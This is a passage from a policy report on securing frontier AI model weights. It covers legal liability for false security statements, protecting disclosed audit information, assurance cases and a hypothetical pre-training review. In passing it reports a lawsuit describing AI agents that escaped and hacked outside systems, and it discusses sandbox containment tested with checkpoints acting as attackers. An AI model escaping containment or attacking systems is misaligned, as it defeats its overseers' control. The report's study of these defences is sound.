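Developers can reply that these intrusions are good news, because Hacktron and Cathedral both reported what they found and both developers shut off the access within a day of learning of it. OpenAI then hired both groups. On 2 November, it announced that Cathedral would help test its defences, and Zhang, in *Partnering with OpenAI*, says that Hacktron's researchers will concentrate on connections with outside services. Most importantly, there is no evidence that any of the intruders accessed weights. Infobae compares each AI company to two businesses, one guarding its models like a vault and the other running an ordinary office, and argues that the intruders got only into the office.

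The developers are right that the break-ins don't show that anyone could have taken weights. It would also be unfair to rate a company lower for flaws it invites people to find, since companies that avoid outside testing may well have worse ones.

But the researchers' failure to reach weights is weak evidence that the weight storage is secure, because they don't seem to have tried very hard. Hacktron stopped as soon as it had proved its access to the code, and Cathedral says it limited what it opened. A thief would have kept going, and could have searched the code for a route to the storage and searched the messages for people to target next.

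Disclosure also depends on an honest person finding the flaw first. Excluding the forum from the bug bounty discouraged researchers who follow the rules but wouldn't have deterred a criminal. Some independent researchers told the New York Times that OpenAI initially disregarded their findings, and a flaw stays open while the report goes unread.

The best way to settle the argument is to have a red team start where the researchers stopped, with an ordinary employee's account and its usual connections to code and messages, and try to reach a dummy weight file. If the team fails after a serious attempt, the developer has some evidence that its weight storage is separate from its everyday office systems. Without such a test, a reviewer can rely only on the developer's claim that they are separate.

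## Legal liability for false statements about security

A developer that falsely tells a reviewer its weight storage is separate from its office systems may be breaking the law, depending largely on who receives the claim. It can be a crime to make the claim in a letter to a federal agency, while making it in conversation with a private auditor can have no legal consequences.

| Route | What someone must prove | Who can sue | Consequences | Example |
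|---|---|---|---|---|
| US False Claims Act | A false statement, made knowingly or recklessly, that is material to a government payment | Justice Department or a whistleblower | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty per claim | MORSECORP, settled in 2025 |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | A material claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers; no intent needed | FTC | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it | Zoom, settled in 2020 |
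| Securities fraud | A material falsehood, told knowingly or recklessly, in connection with share trading; investors must also show reliance and loss | SEC or investors | Damages, civil penalties, bans on serving as an officer | SolarWinds; SEC dropped the case in 2025 |
| Prospectus liability (section 11 of the Securities Act) | A material falsehood or omission in the registration statement; no intent needed | Buyers of the shares | Their losses, up to the offering price | WorldCom, settlements in 2005 |
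| False statements to federal officials (18 USC 1001) | A material falsehood, told knowingly and wilfully | Federal prosecutors | Up to five years in prison, and fines | Martha Stewart's conviction in 2004 |
| California SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about following the developer's own framework | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | None known |
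| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, supplied intentionally or negligently | European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None yet |

A statement is material if it could influence a decision by the people it is meant for. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have brought a public case under any of these laws over a false statement about weight security, so the best guides are cases about other kinds of security.

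### MORSECORP's score

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, had Army and Air Force contracts that required it to implement every control in NIST SP 800-171. On 21 January 2021, it told the Defense Department that it had scored 104 out of a possible 110. In July 2022, a consultant found that the company had implemented only 22% of the controls and that its real score was −142, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*.

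MORSECORP left the score of 104 in the department's system for more than ten months after learning this. In January 2023, its head of security, Kevin Berich, sued the company and its chief executive on the government's behalf. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement* reports that he alleged the company had won contracts worth tens of millions of dollars through false statements. The government served a subpoena in March, and MORSECORP corrected its score in June.

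The company agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* lists the facts the company admitted. Besides the wrong score, the company had gone three years without a full written security plan for its systems and used an outside email host without making sure the host met the required standard. Berich received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement.

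The case settled without a court decision, and the company did not admit that anyone knew the score of 104 was wrong when it was submitted. The failure to correct the score was much easier to prove, because the consultant's report was dated. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes this as the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score after an outsider found a lower one. A reviewer should therefore require the developer to correct any signed statement that proves wrong within a set number of days.

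Under the Act, "knowingly" includes deliberately avoiding the truth and recklessly disregarding it, so officers who sign a security statement without checking it can't defend themselves by saying they believed it. If an agency pays $10 million in 12 monthly invoices for an AI service worth only $6 million given its actual security, the developer could owe $12 million, three times the overpayment, plus roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each invoice.

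Materiality is harder to prove. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment in a contract doesn't automatically make it material. If the government knew about a violation and paid anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. An agency that keeps buying from a developer it knows is missing important controls may therefore weaken its case against that developer.

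The Act's main limit for AI developers is that it protects only government money. An agency that buys chatbot subscriptions may never ask how the developer stores the weights, so there may be no false statement to sue over. The agency could instead make weight security a condition of payment in the contract. Even then, the settlements might be too small to deter a frontier developer. By April 2025 the Justice Department had reached nine settlements under its cyber-fraud initiative, and the two largest were $11 million each, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Each of those two was less than 4% of the cost of a $300 million training run.

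### The SolarWinds case

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in its updates. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It alleged that they had misled investors, partly through a "Security Statement" on the company's website covering password rules and access controls, among other things. The SEC said internal documents described much worse practices.

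On 18 July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim over the Security Statement proceed. He thought the SEC had adequately alleged that the passages on passwords and access controls were false. Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* explains that he dismissed the claims over the company's other public statements before the attack as "puffery", meaning promotion too vague for an investor to rely on. (The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* dates the ruling to July 2025, but its own citation gives the correct year.)

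A judge at that stage assumes that the allegations are true, so no court decided whether the Security Statement was false. The SEC's case then got weaker. The agency conceded that SolarWinds had implemented practices described in the statement, including role-based access and password complexity rules, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* adds that Brown hadn't drafted the statement, and that the company had published it for customers nearly a year before it sold shares to the public.

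The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never finalized it. The SEC dropped the case on 20 November 2025 and can't bring it again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's "discretion", and neither defendant admitted wrongdoing. SolarWinds' shareholders had sued separately, and the company agreed in 2022 to pay them $26 million.

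The 2024 ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it is a warning to developers that a website security page written for customers can support a claim by investors. The SEC's later concession shows that a company can truthfully say it uses role-based access and still let far too many people into its most important systems. A reviewer who wants a statement that someone could later prove false should ask for one that contains a number or describes a test.

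### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026 and began trading on 19 November, after selling $81.3 billion of shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. Under section 11, a company is liable for a material falsehood in its registration statement even if the mistake was honest. Directors and the executives who sign the statement are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated properly. After the collapse of WorldCom, a telecoms company, a dozen former directors agreed in 2005 to pay investors about $25 million of their own money.

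Most of what Anthropic's filing says about security is a warning. CBS News reports that the filing mentions attacks by nation-states and insiders, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company says it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. Investors can rarely prove a warning false, and such warnings help protect the company if its security fails.

The exception is a warning that something could happen when it already has. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed users' personal data, and its parent company, Alphabet, didn't mention the flaw in its next quarterly reports to investors. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the reports could be misleading, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic seems to have avoided this mistake with fake job applicants. Constantin quotes one of the company's securities filings as saying that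 such applicants had already targeted it.

In the filing, Anthropic stated as fact that it had delayed pre-training of a new frontier model to strengthen its safeguards against theft of weights, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Investors might have a legal claim if there had been no delay, or if it had a different cause, such as a late shipment of chips. Nothing public suggests either. Internal schedules would settle the matter, and a court could order Anthropic to produce them.

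A lawyer would also compare the filing with the delay of at least six weeks that Amodei later announced in an essay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) dates the essay to 30 November. It isn't clear whether the announced delay is the one in the October filing or an extension of it.

Investors seem to care about the subject. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of 30 November, although the filing had already disclosed a delay and the price may have risen for other reasons. If a false statement had inflated the offering price by even 1%, buyers would have overpaid by about $813 million, which is 813 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

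### Statements to customers

The FTC doesn't have to show that a company meant to deceive anyone. In 2020 it alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for video meetings while keeping keys that could let Zoom access the meetings. Zoom settled and had to set up a security programme, but paid no fine.

The FTC might struggle to show that a false claim about weight security was material, because someone choosing a chatbot probably doesn't care how many engineers can copy its weights. A business that keeps its own customised model on the developer's servers has more reason to care.

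The FTC confirmed to CBS News that it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). In subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, the agency requested records of safety incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. It is investigating possibly misleading safety claims and plans to make executives testify, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Those requests could cover claims about weight security, but there is no public sign that the FTC is pursuing such claims.

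By early December, the inquiry hadn't produced a public complaint or settlement. Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work, told a Senate hearing that he couldn't discuss non-public investigations. According to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*, he was answering a question about Google, but the same rule presumably applies to the other two companies.

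Other lawsuits have a different focus. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over young users' safety and mental health. In November, Public Citizen and three other groups sued five developers under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by describing AI agents that escaped and hacked outside systems, and asks for a court order instead of damages.

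### Statements to officials

The federal false-statement law applies even if the speaker wasn't under oath. Prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, so the law doesn't punish honest mistakes. In 2004, a jury convicted the businesswoman Martha Stewart of lying to federal investigators about a share sale, and she spent five months in prison, although prosecutors never charged her with insider trading. The closest security case was brought under a related law. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation by hiding a data breach, and he received probation.

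California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover how it secures unreleased weights, so a false claim to be following that part of the framework would violate the law. The state doesn't have to prove a deliberate lie, but statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce this.

The European rule is the strictest on paper, since negligence is enough for liability and an incomplete answer can violate it. For a developer with €50 billion in worldwide turnover, 3% is €1.5 billion. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million under its merger rules for saying, during its purchase of WhatsApp, that it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services. The Commission found that Facebook's staff had known it was possible. A developer makes a very similar kind of claim when it tells the Commission that its engineers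 can't copy weights.

### Three sample statements

| Route | "We have industry-leading security" | "Two people must approve any copy of the weights" | "We will reach SL3 before training starts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Very unlikely | Yes, if the government's payment depends on it | If the developer made the promise to win a contract and never meant to keep it |
| FTC Act | Unlikely, as puffery | Yes, if it matters to customers | If the developer had no reasonable basis for it |
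| Securities law | Unlikely, as puffery | Yes, if it matters to investors | If the developer didn't believe it or hid a known obstacle |
| 18 USC 1001 | Very unlikely | Yes, if the speaker knew it was false | If the speaker knew it wouldn't happen |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Possibly, if the developer knew its security was poor | Yes, especially as a claim about its framework | Possibly; breaking a promise in the framework is itself a violation in California |
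| EU AI Act | Possibly, as an incomplete answer | Yes, even if the developer was only careless | Possibly, if the answer left out a known obstacle |

The specific statement would be the easiest of the three to prove false, but its "must" could refer to a written policy. A developer whose administrators copy weights on their own could then produce the policy and say the statement was true. The wording "The storage system blocks any copy that two people haven't approved" would remove that defence.

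A missed forecast isn't a false statement if the developer honestly expected to meet it. American securities law gives extra protection to forecasts that come with proper warnings, except in initial public offerings. A forecast can also become a checkable claim. In October 2024, Anthropic said it would begin sweeping its offices for hidden devices. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* later described the sweeps in the present tense. Anyone with access to the records could compare that description with the dates of the sweeps.

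### Does liability help before a run?

Legal penalties usually arrive much too late to protect the weights. MORSECORP settled more than four years after it submitted its score, and a six-month training run would have ended long before then. Penalties also depend on someone discovering the falsehood, and MORSECORP's case depended on a head of security who was willing to sue his employer. The False Claims Act gives whistleblowers like him 15% to 30% of the recovery, according to Whistleblower Law Collaborative, Berich's lawyers. An AI developer's security chief would get no such reward for reporting a false statement to California.

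The penalty may also be too small. Suppose a false statement lets a developer avoid a delay that would cost $50 million, and there is a 10% chance that anyone finds out. The lie loses money on average only if the penalty is above $500 million. California's $1 million penalty is far below that, but a European fine or an investors' lawsuit might come close. The threat of prison could still deter an officer when a fine wouldn't deter the company.

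Liability can even make developers' statements about security less informative. SolarWinds faced two years of litigation over its detailed security page, while the court dismissed claims over its vaguer statements early. A sensible lawyer might therefore advise a developer to replace "two people must approve any copy" with "we take a rigorous approach to security".

A reviewer can't stop developers from becoming vaguer in public, but can refuse to accept vague answers in a review. The developer should have to submit specific statements signed by a named officer, such as this one:

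*On 4 January 2027, the storage system for this run blocked every copy of a checkpoint that two people had not approved. Fourteen accounts could change that rule. I watched a test on that date. I will report any change within two working days.*

This liability helps before the run, even if nobody ever sues. An officer who is personally responsible for a statement that there are 14 accounts will probably ask someone to count them, and may find that there are 60. The statement also records what the officer knew, which is usually the hardest thing for prosecutors to prove.

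American financial law shows why that record matters. Since 2002, chief executives of listed companies have had to certify their financial reports, and a wilfully false certification is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under that law. He blamed his subordinates, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 even though five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. That defence would have been harder to sustain if the law had also required him to describe what he had checked himself.

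If only the security chief signs the security statement, the company can blame that person for problems that the chief executive refused to pay to fix. Brown spent two years as a defendant over a statement he hadn't drafted. It would be fairer if the chief executive also signed and the security chief could attach a list of exceptions that nobody else may edit.

The signed statement should go to someone whom it is illegal to mislead. 18 USC 1001 already protects federal reviewers but not private auditors. A private auditor could ask the developer to submit the same document to a federal agency that is reviewing the run. If no agency is reviewing it, the auditor's contract could require the developer to pay a large fixed sum for any statement that turns out to be false.

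## Protecting the security information a developer discloses

The more specific a developer's signed statement is, the more it would help a thief. For example, a reviewer who learns that 14 accounts can switch off two-person approval will want to know whose accounts they are, but a thief who obtained that list would know whose passwords to steal.

A thorough security review produces information that would help an attacker however well the system is designed, such as lists of unfixed flaws, the names of people with access and the location of every backup. Still, security engineers often argue that a good system should be safe even if the attacker knows how it works, and they are right about much of a developer's protection. For example, a limit on outbound data (an egress cap) slows a thief just as much if the thief knows about it.

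A reviewer who collects these details from several developers also becomes a target. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance per year of losing their own security file, so thieves take 0.1 files a year on average. If a reviewer holds copies of all five files and has a 5% chance per year of a break-in, that adds another 0.25. The reviews would more than triple the expected losses.

### What the law protects

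Some companies hesitate to share security information with the government because the public might obtain it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Security-Related Information*. Congress has passed several laws to reassure them. The main ones are below, with their Californian and European counterparts.

| Protection | What it covers | Who may see it | What breaks or limits it |
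|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), Exemption 4 | Confidential business information held by federal agencies | Agency staff | The company hasn't kept it private, or release would do no foreseeable harm |
| Trade Secrets Act | Business secrets that federal employees learn at work | Officials with legal authority | Another law authorises release; state officials and most private auditors aren't covered |
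| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) | Security information that companies submit voluntarily | Trained government staff and contractors who need it | The company submits it in place of something a regulation requires |
| Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information | Chemical plants' security plans and assessments | Authorised users who need it | The program behind it lapsed in 2023 |
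| Nuclear Safeguards Information | Security plans for nuclear plants and some materials | People who need it and, in most cases, have passed an FBI check | It covers only nuclear facilities and materials |
| Select agent records exemption | Who holds which agent, and the security at each site | Federal agencies, which may share it for limited purposes | It doesn't cover a laboratory's own records, which state law may open |
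| California SB 53 | Parts of published documents that would harm security or reveal trade secrets | The developer | The developer must describe and justify each cut, and keep the original for five years |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Information that authorities obtain under the Act | EU and national authorities and others applying the Act | Criminal law may require disclosure; authorities may share it with some foreign regulators |

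FOIA lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* explains that for decades, courts deciding whether an agency could withhold business information asked whether its release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information again. That test was a poor fit for security information, because a list of unfixed flaws is more useful to thieves than to competitors.

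The Supreme Court replaced the test in 2019, after a South Dakota newspaper asked the government how much each store took in food stamps. The Court held, six to three, that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*). That left open whether information counts as confidential without a promise, so a federal reviewer should give the promise in writing before accepting any documents.

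The Trade Secrets Act reinforces this with a prison term of up to a year for a federal employee who unlawfully reveals such information. Neither law does much to restrict a private auditor, whose duty of confidentiality comes mainly from a contract with the developer.

PCII has stricter handling rules, but it fits a mandatory review badly. The *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions* from the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explains that a company can't submit information under the scheme instead of complying with a regulation, and that the government can't base regulatory action on that information. A reviewer with the power to refuse a run therefore couldn't base a refusal on what a PCII submission revealed. The scheme would suit a voluntary review better, if the developer could show that its data centres are critical infrastructure.

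The nuclear category is probably the best model for AI because it requires both a need to know and a check on the reader's background. Coyle, in *ChemLock and Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information*, notes that CISA didn't extend the chemical category's protection to ChemLock, the voluntary program that remains, because it saw no legal authority to do so. A law on AI security should therefore keep the information confidential even if Congress lets the review program expire.

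### Two failures of government custody

These laws punish officials who leak, but they don't stop hackers. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, where CISA kept chemical plants' security plans. CISA (2024) told companies that the intruder might have accessed security plans and vulnerability assessments submitted between June 2007 and July 2023. The system also held personal details of 506,191 people, which the plants had submitted for terrorism checks.

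CISA said it had found no evidence that the intruder took any data or got beyond the device they entered through, and that all the data was encrypted. But a notice to Congress, which Republican senator Grassley (2025) attached to a letter demanding more answers, says the system was so antiquated that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". CISA also found copies of the encryption keys in the same environment, though it said the intruder couldn't have seen them.

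The intruder also got into the CISA Gateway, which CISA uses to share PCII submissions with authorised users, according to its *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Management System* (2024). So in one week, an intruder compromised systems used for two of the categories in the table, although CISA saw no sign that anyone had taken records from either. CISA tells the rest of the government how to defend itself, and on 19 January it had ordered other agencies to deal with flaws in the same product through which the intruder got in. A new AI office with fewer security specialists would probably be easier to break into.

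The chemical program had ended six months before the intrusion, but CISA was still storing plans it could no longer enforce. CISA did not write to the companies until 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion. An AI developer would need to hear about an intrusion within days, in time to change passwords, move backups and fix the flaws described in its file.

The thefts that the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced in 2015 were much larger. OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* puts the number of people affected at about 22.1 million. Thieves took background investigation records on 21.5 million people, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, and personnel records on 4.2 million. Many experts attribute the thefts to hackers working with the Chinese government.

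The order of events matters more to AI developers than the totals. By March 2014, intruders had taken manuals and information about the design of OPM's systems, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). A congressional report quoted by Krebs on Security (2016) calls this material "a roadmap to the OPM IT environment". OPM expelled one intruder on 27 May, but another had logged in with a contractor's credentials three weeks earlier and remained. Intruders took the background files that July and August, the personnel records in December, and the fingerprints starting in March 2015.

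The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concludes that the thefts of 2014 and 2015 were probably connected. If so, the manuals taken in the first theft may well have helped the thieves find the files taken in the second, though nobody has proved it. A thief could use a developer's security file in the same way to find its weights.

### Holding less information

Having examiners read documents on the developer's premises is the surest way to protect those documents from a break-in at the reviewer's office, because the review then creates no new copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of an audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI model could summarise material too sensitive to share at all. The auditors would then have to trust the summaries, so someone should compare a sample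 of the summaries with the originals.

Examiners can also keep only their conclusions and leave the evidence with the developer. A record such as "Requirement 41: met, tested on 14 January" is enough for most later purposes. Records of failed requirements are more sensitive, because even a short description may help a thief find the weakness.

Splitting the work among examiners limits what any one of them could leak. But some weaknesses appear only when someone reads two parts together. For example, one part may show that an engineer can copy encrypted checkpoints, and another that the same engineer can use the keys. If each examiner reads only one part, nobody will see both facts. One trusted lead examiner should therefore read everything, on site.

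If a reviewer takes no documents away, the developer could rewrite them later. A cryptographic hash, which can also identify copies of a checkpoint, lets the reviewer detect such changes. The hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. The developer gives the reviewer only the hash. If a dispute arises, the developer produces the file, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

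A plain hash can give away a short document. If a file contains only "The egress cap is 10 GB a day", a thief could hash every plausible number and see which one matches. The developer prevents this by joining a long random number to the document first:

c = H(r ‖ d)

Here d is the document, r is the random number, H is the hash function, ‖ means "joined to", and c is the string that the reviewer keeps. Someone who has c but not r can't feasibly work out d by guessing. The developer should hash each document separately so that it can later reveal one without revealing the rest.

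A hash proves only that a document hasn't changed. The document may have been false from the start, so examiners still have to compare it with the live systems. The developer could also claim to have lost the file, so the review's rules should treat a missing document as a failed requirement.

### A review that leaves the documents behind

An invented example shows how these methods work together:

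1. On 4 January 2027, a developer sends the reviewer a list of 60 documents, describing each only by type, with a hash for each.
2. On 11 January, four examiners arrive without phones or laptops. They bring one offline computer, which will stay on site. The developer gives them the documents and random numbers, and 59 of the 60 hashes match. The developer explains that it updated its list of administrators on 8 January, so the examiners ask for both versions and find out who was added.
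3. Three examiners each take one subject: networks, storage or staff. The lead examiner reads everything. They all check what they read against the live systems.
4. The storage examiner discovers that one backup server accepts copies without a second person's approval. The details go into a worksheet, which stays in a safe that opens only with one key from the reviewer and one from the developer.
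5. On 22 January, the examiners leave with a list of the requirements the developer met, a count of open findings, and the worksheet's hash.
6. In February, the lead examiner returns, opens the safe with the developer, and confirms that the server now blocks the copy.

A thief who broke into the reviewer's office on 1 February would learn that the developer's security had a serious flaw, but not where the flaw was. If the developer later denied knowing about the flaw, the worksheet would show what the examiners had told the developer, and the hash would show that nobody had edited the worksheet since.

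The examiners still remember much of what they see, so they need vetting as strict as that of the developer's own staff. They also can't show a puzzling document to an outside specialist or compare two developers' plans side by side. Sometimes a government will have to take copies, for instance to prosecute someone, and it should then copy as little as possible and delete the copies promptly. Article 78 already requires European authorities to request only what is strictly necessary and to delete it when they no longer need it.

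### What secrecy costs

If a reviewer publishes only "approved", outsiders can't tell a strict review from a lenient one. Critics make this complaint about the unpublished US testing framework. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues.

The government can reasonably hide some of its tests. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them, and questions about weapons may themselves be dangerous. These reasons don't justify hiding the standard a model has to meet. RAND has published its 262 controls for SL3, and a thief who reads them doesn't learn which ones a particular developer lacks.

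Secrecy can also hide a reviewer's carelessness. A watchdog group's request for Texas A&M's records uncovered infections that federal inspectors had missed. A review of weight security couldn't be that open, but an independent official with the right clearance could read the full file on site and report publicly on whether the reviewer had done the job properly.

Much of the result is safe to publish:

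| Subject | Safe to publish | Better kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The level assessed and the version of the list | The exact tests, if knowing them would make cheating easier |
| Scope | The kinds of system examined and left out | Addresses, suppliers and backup locations |
| Date | When the review took place and when its result expires | The date of any surprise visit |
| Effort | The number of examiners, their days on site and who paid them | Names of examiners whom spies might approach |
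| Findings | The number still open, by severity, with deadlines | What the open findings are |
| Omissions | The kind of material cut from the report, and why | The material itself |

A public summary of the invented review could read:

*Level assessed: SL3, using RAND's list of August 2026. Scope: the training cluster, checkpoint storage and backups for one run, but not the office network. Dates: 11–22 January 2027. Effort: four examiners, 40 working days in total. Open findings: one serious, due for repair by 15 February; four moderate, due by 1 March.*

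The US government already publishes similar information about its own security. Federal law requires an independent evaluation of each agency's information security every year, and the FTC Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2024 Audit of the FTC's Information Security Program and Practices* (2024) is public with the sensitive details redacted.

The number of open findings is the hardest item to judge. A capable thief already assumes that every developer has some flaws, so they learn little from the number alone. But a thief choosing among five developers might start with the one with the largest number of serious findings. The reviewer could wait a few weeks before publishing the count so that the developer can fix the worst flaws first. The delay should have a fixed limit, because otherwise a developer could keep a bad result secret by never finishing the repairs.

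## From evidence to a decision

To decide whether training can start, a reviewer has to judge how the open findings together affect the security of the weights. Counting them isn't enough. One serious flaw may give a thief direct access to the weights, while another is harmless because a different control covers it.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system will do what it needs to do. The best-known kind is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to developing a system, including training it.

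For weight security, the top claim specifies the weights, the attacker and the period, as in "These weights will withstand a criminal syndicate or a single insider until March 2028." The developer breaks this into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and states what facts would make each claim false or its evidence worthless. Suppose the claim is that no one person can copy a checkpoint, and the evidence is a test in which the system blocked an engineer. The claim is false if an administrator can switch off the control. If the engineer never had permission to open the file, the claim may still be true, but the test doesn't support it.

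A checklist shows whether each control exists. A developer with 257 of RAND's 262 controls for SL3 would score 98%, but the missing five could still leave a way in. An assurance case requires the reviewer to work out how the controls depend on one another. If seven claims must all be true, and the reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all seven hold is only about 70%, assuming independent errors. Controls that back each other up reduce the risk. If two independent controls each fail to stop a thief 10% of the time, both fail only 1% of the time.

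The main weakness of an assurance case is that the developer writes it and can argue toward a conclusion it has already chosen. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. A reviewer of an assurance case should therefore spend most of the time trying to refute its claims.

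Safety cases about a model's behaviour often depend on weight security too. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes the argument that strong controls would stop a model from causing a catastrophe. Controls that run on the developer's servers don't restrain a stolen copy, so a case that relies on them also needs a claim that nobody will steal the weights.

### OpenAI's proposal

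On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. That complexity is a weaker reason to accept less rigor for weight security, which depends on ordinary computer systems such as storage, accounts and network connections.

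The security measures mostly aim to keep a model contained. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, research infrastructure and network perimeter, using checkpoints from frontier runs as the attackers. OpenAI also wants them to keep uneditable records of agents' actions and have a system that can pause a run automatically. A strong perimeter would also hinder thieves, but a developer could do all this and still leave a single engineer able to copy a checkpoint. Testing with checkpoints also puts copies of the weights near systems that may be about to fail, so the case should cover those copies.

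The proposal comes late for weight security. Reinforcement learning usually follows pre-training, so a checkpoint worth stealing already exists by the time it starts. A reviewer would want the security part of the case before pre-training.

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. Its own staff conduct the reviews, with oversight from a board committee. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wasn't sure the September proposal would be enough, but thought fully carrying it out would be a huge improvement.

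### A hypothetical review

A hypothetical developer plans to start a training run on 3 May 2027 and needs to meet SL3. It expects the first dangerous checkpoint on 2 August. On 1 March it submits its security case, a SOC 2 Type II report, and a recent red-team report with three serious findings still open. Forty people have read access to the checkpoints.

Four examiners spend 8–19 March on site. The developer then gets a week to correct factual errors, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for any audit, though it can't change the conclusions. The examiners reach these results:

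| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff follow routine rules, such as closing the accounts of people who leave | SOC 2 report on the old cluster, and a sample of records from the new one | Stands |
| A 2 TB weight file would take at least 200 days to leave over the network | Examiners sent out a dummy file at full speed, and only 10 GB left in a day | Stands |
| An outsider who takes over an office account can't reach the checkpoints | Red-team report | Fails: the team got in through a shared software tool |
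| No one person can copy a checkpoint | Red-team report | Fails: an administrator could switch off two-person approval |
| Somebody would notice an attempted theft in time | Red-team report | Fails: nobody answered an alarm on Saturday until Monday |
| The developer knows where every copy is | A list of storage systems | Lacks evidence: nobody has traced a checkpoint on the new cluster |
| Everyone who can read checkpoints has passed vetting | Records for 31 of the 40 | Lacks evidence for nine contractors |

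The SOC 2 report supports only one of the seven claims, and even for that one the examiners needed records from the new cluster. The examiners also have to look for claims that the developer left out. This developer left out disks, which the network limit doesn't affect. The examiners visit the server room and find that technicians work in pairs to remove failed disks and destroy them on site, so they add a claim about disks to the case and accept it.

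The developer should fix the two-person rule before it shortens the list of 40 readers. On the earlier assumption that one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights, halving the list lowers the chance that it includes a thief from 3.9% to 2%. A two-person rule that works lowers the chance of a theft by the 40 to about 0.08%. Forty readers is still a lot, and a shorter list would also give hackers fewer passwords to steal.

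On 2 April the reviewer approves the run with conditions. Approving it outright would ignore three known ways in which the protection fails. The reviewer does not refuse the run because the developer can fix these three failures in April and, by early July, finish software that stops readers from copying whole checkpoints. That leaves a month before the first dangerous checkpoint, so the plan passes the lead-time test.

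### Conditions with a test, a date and a consequence

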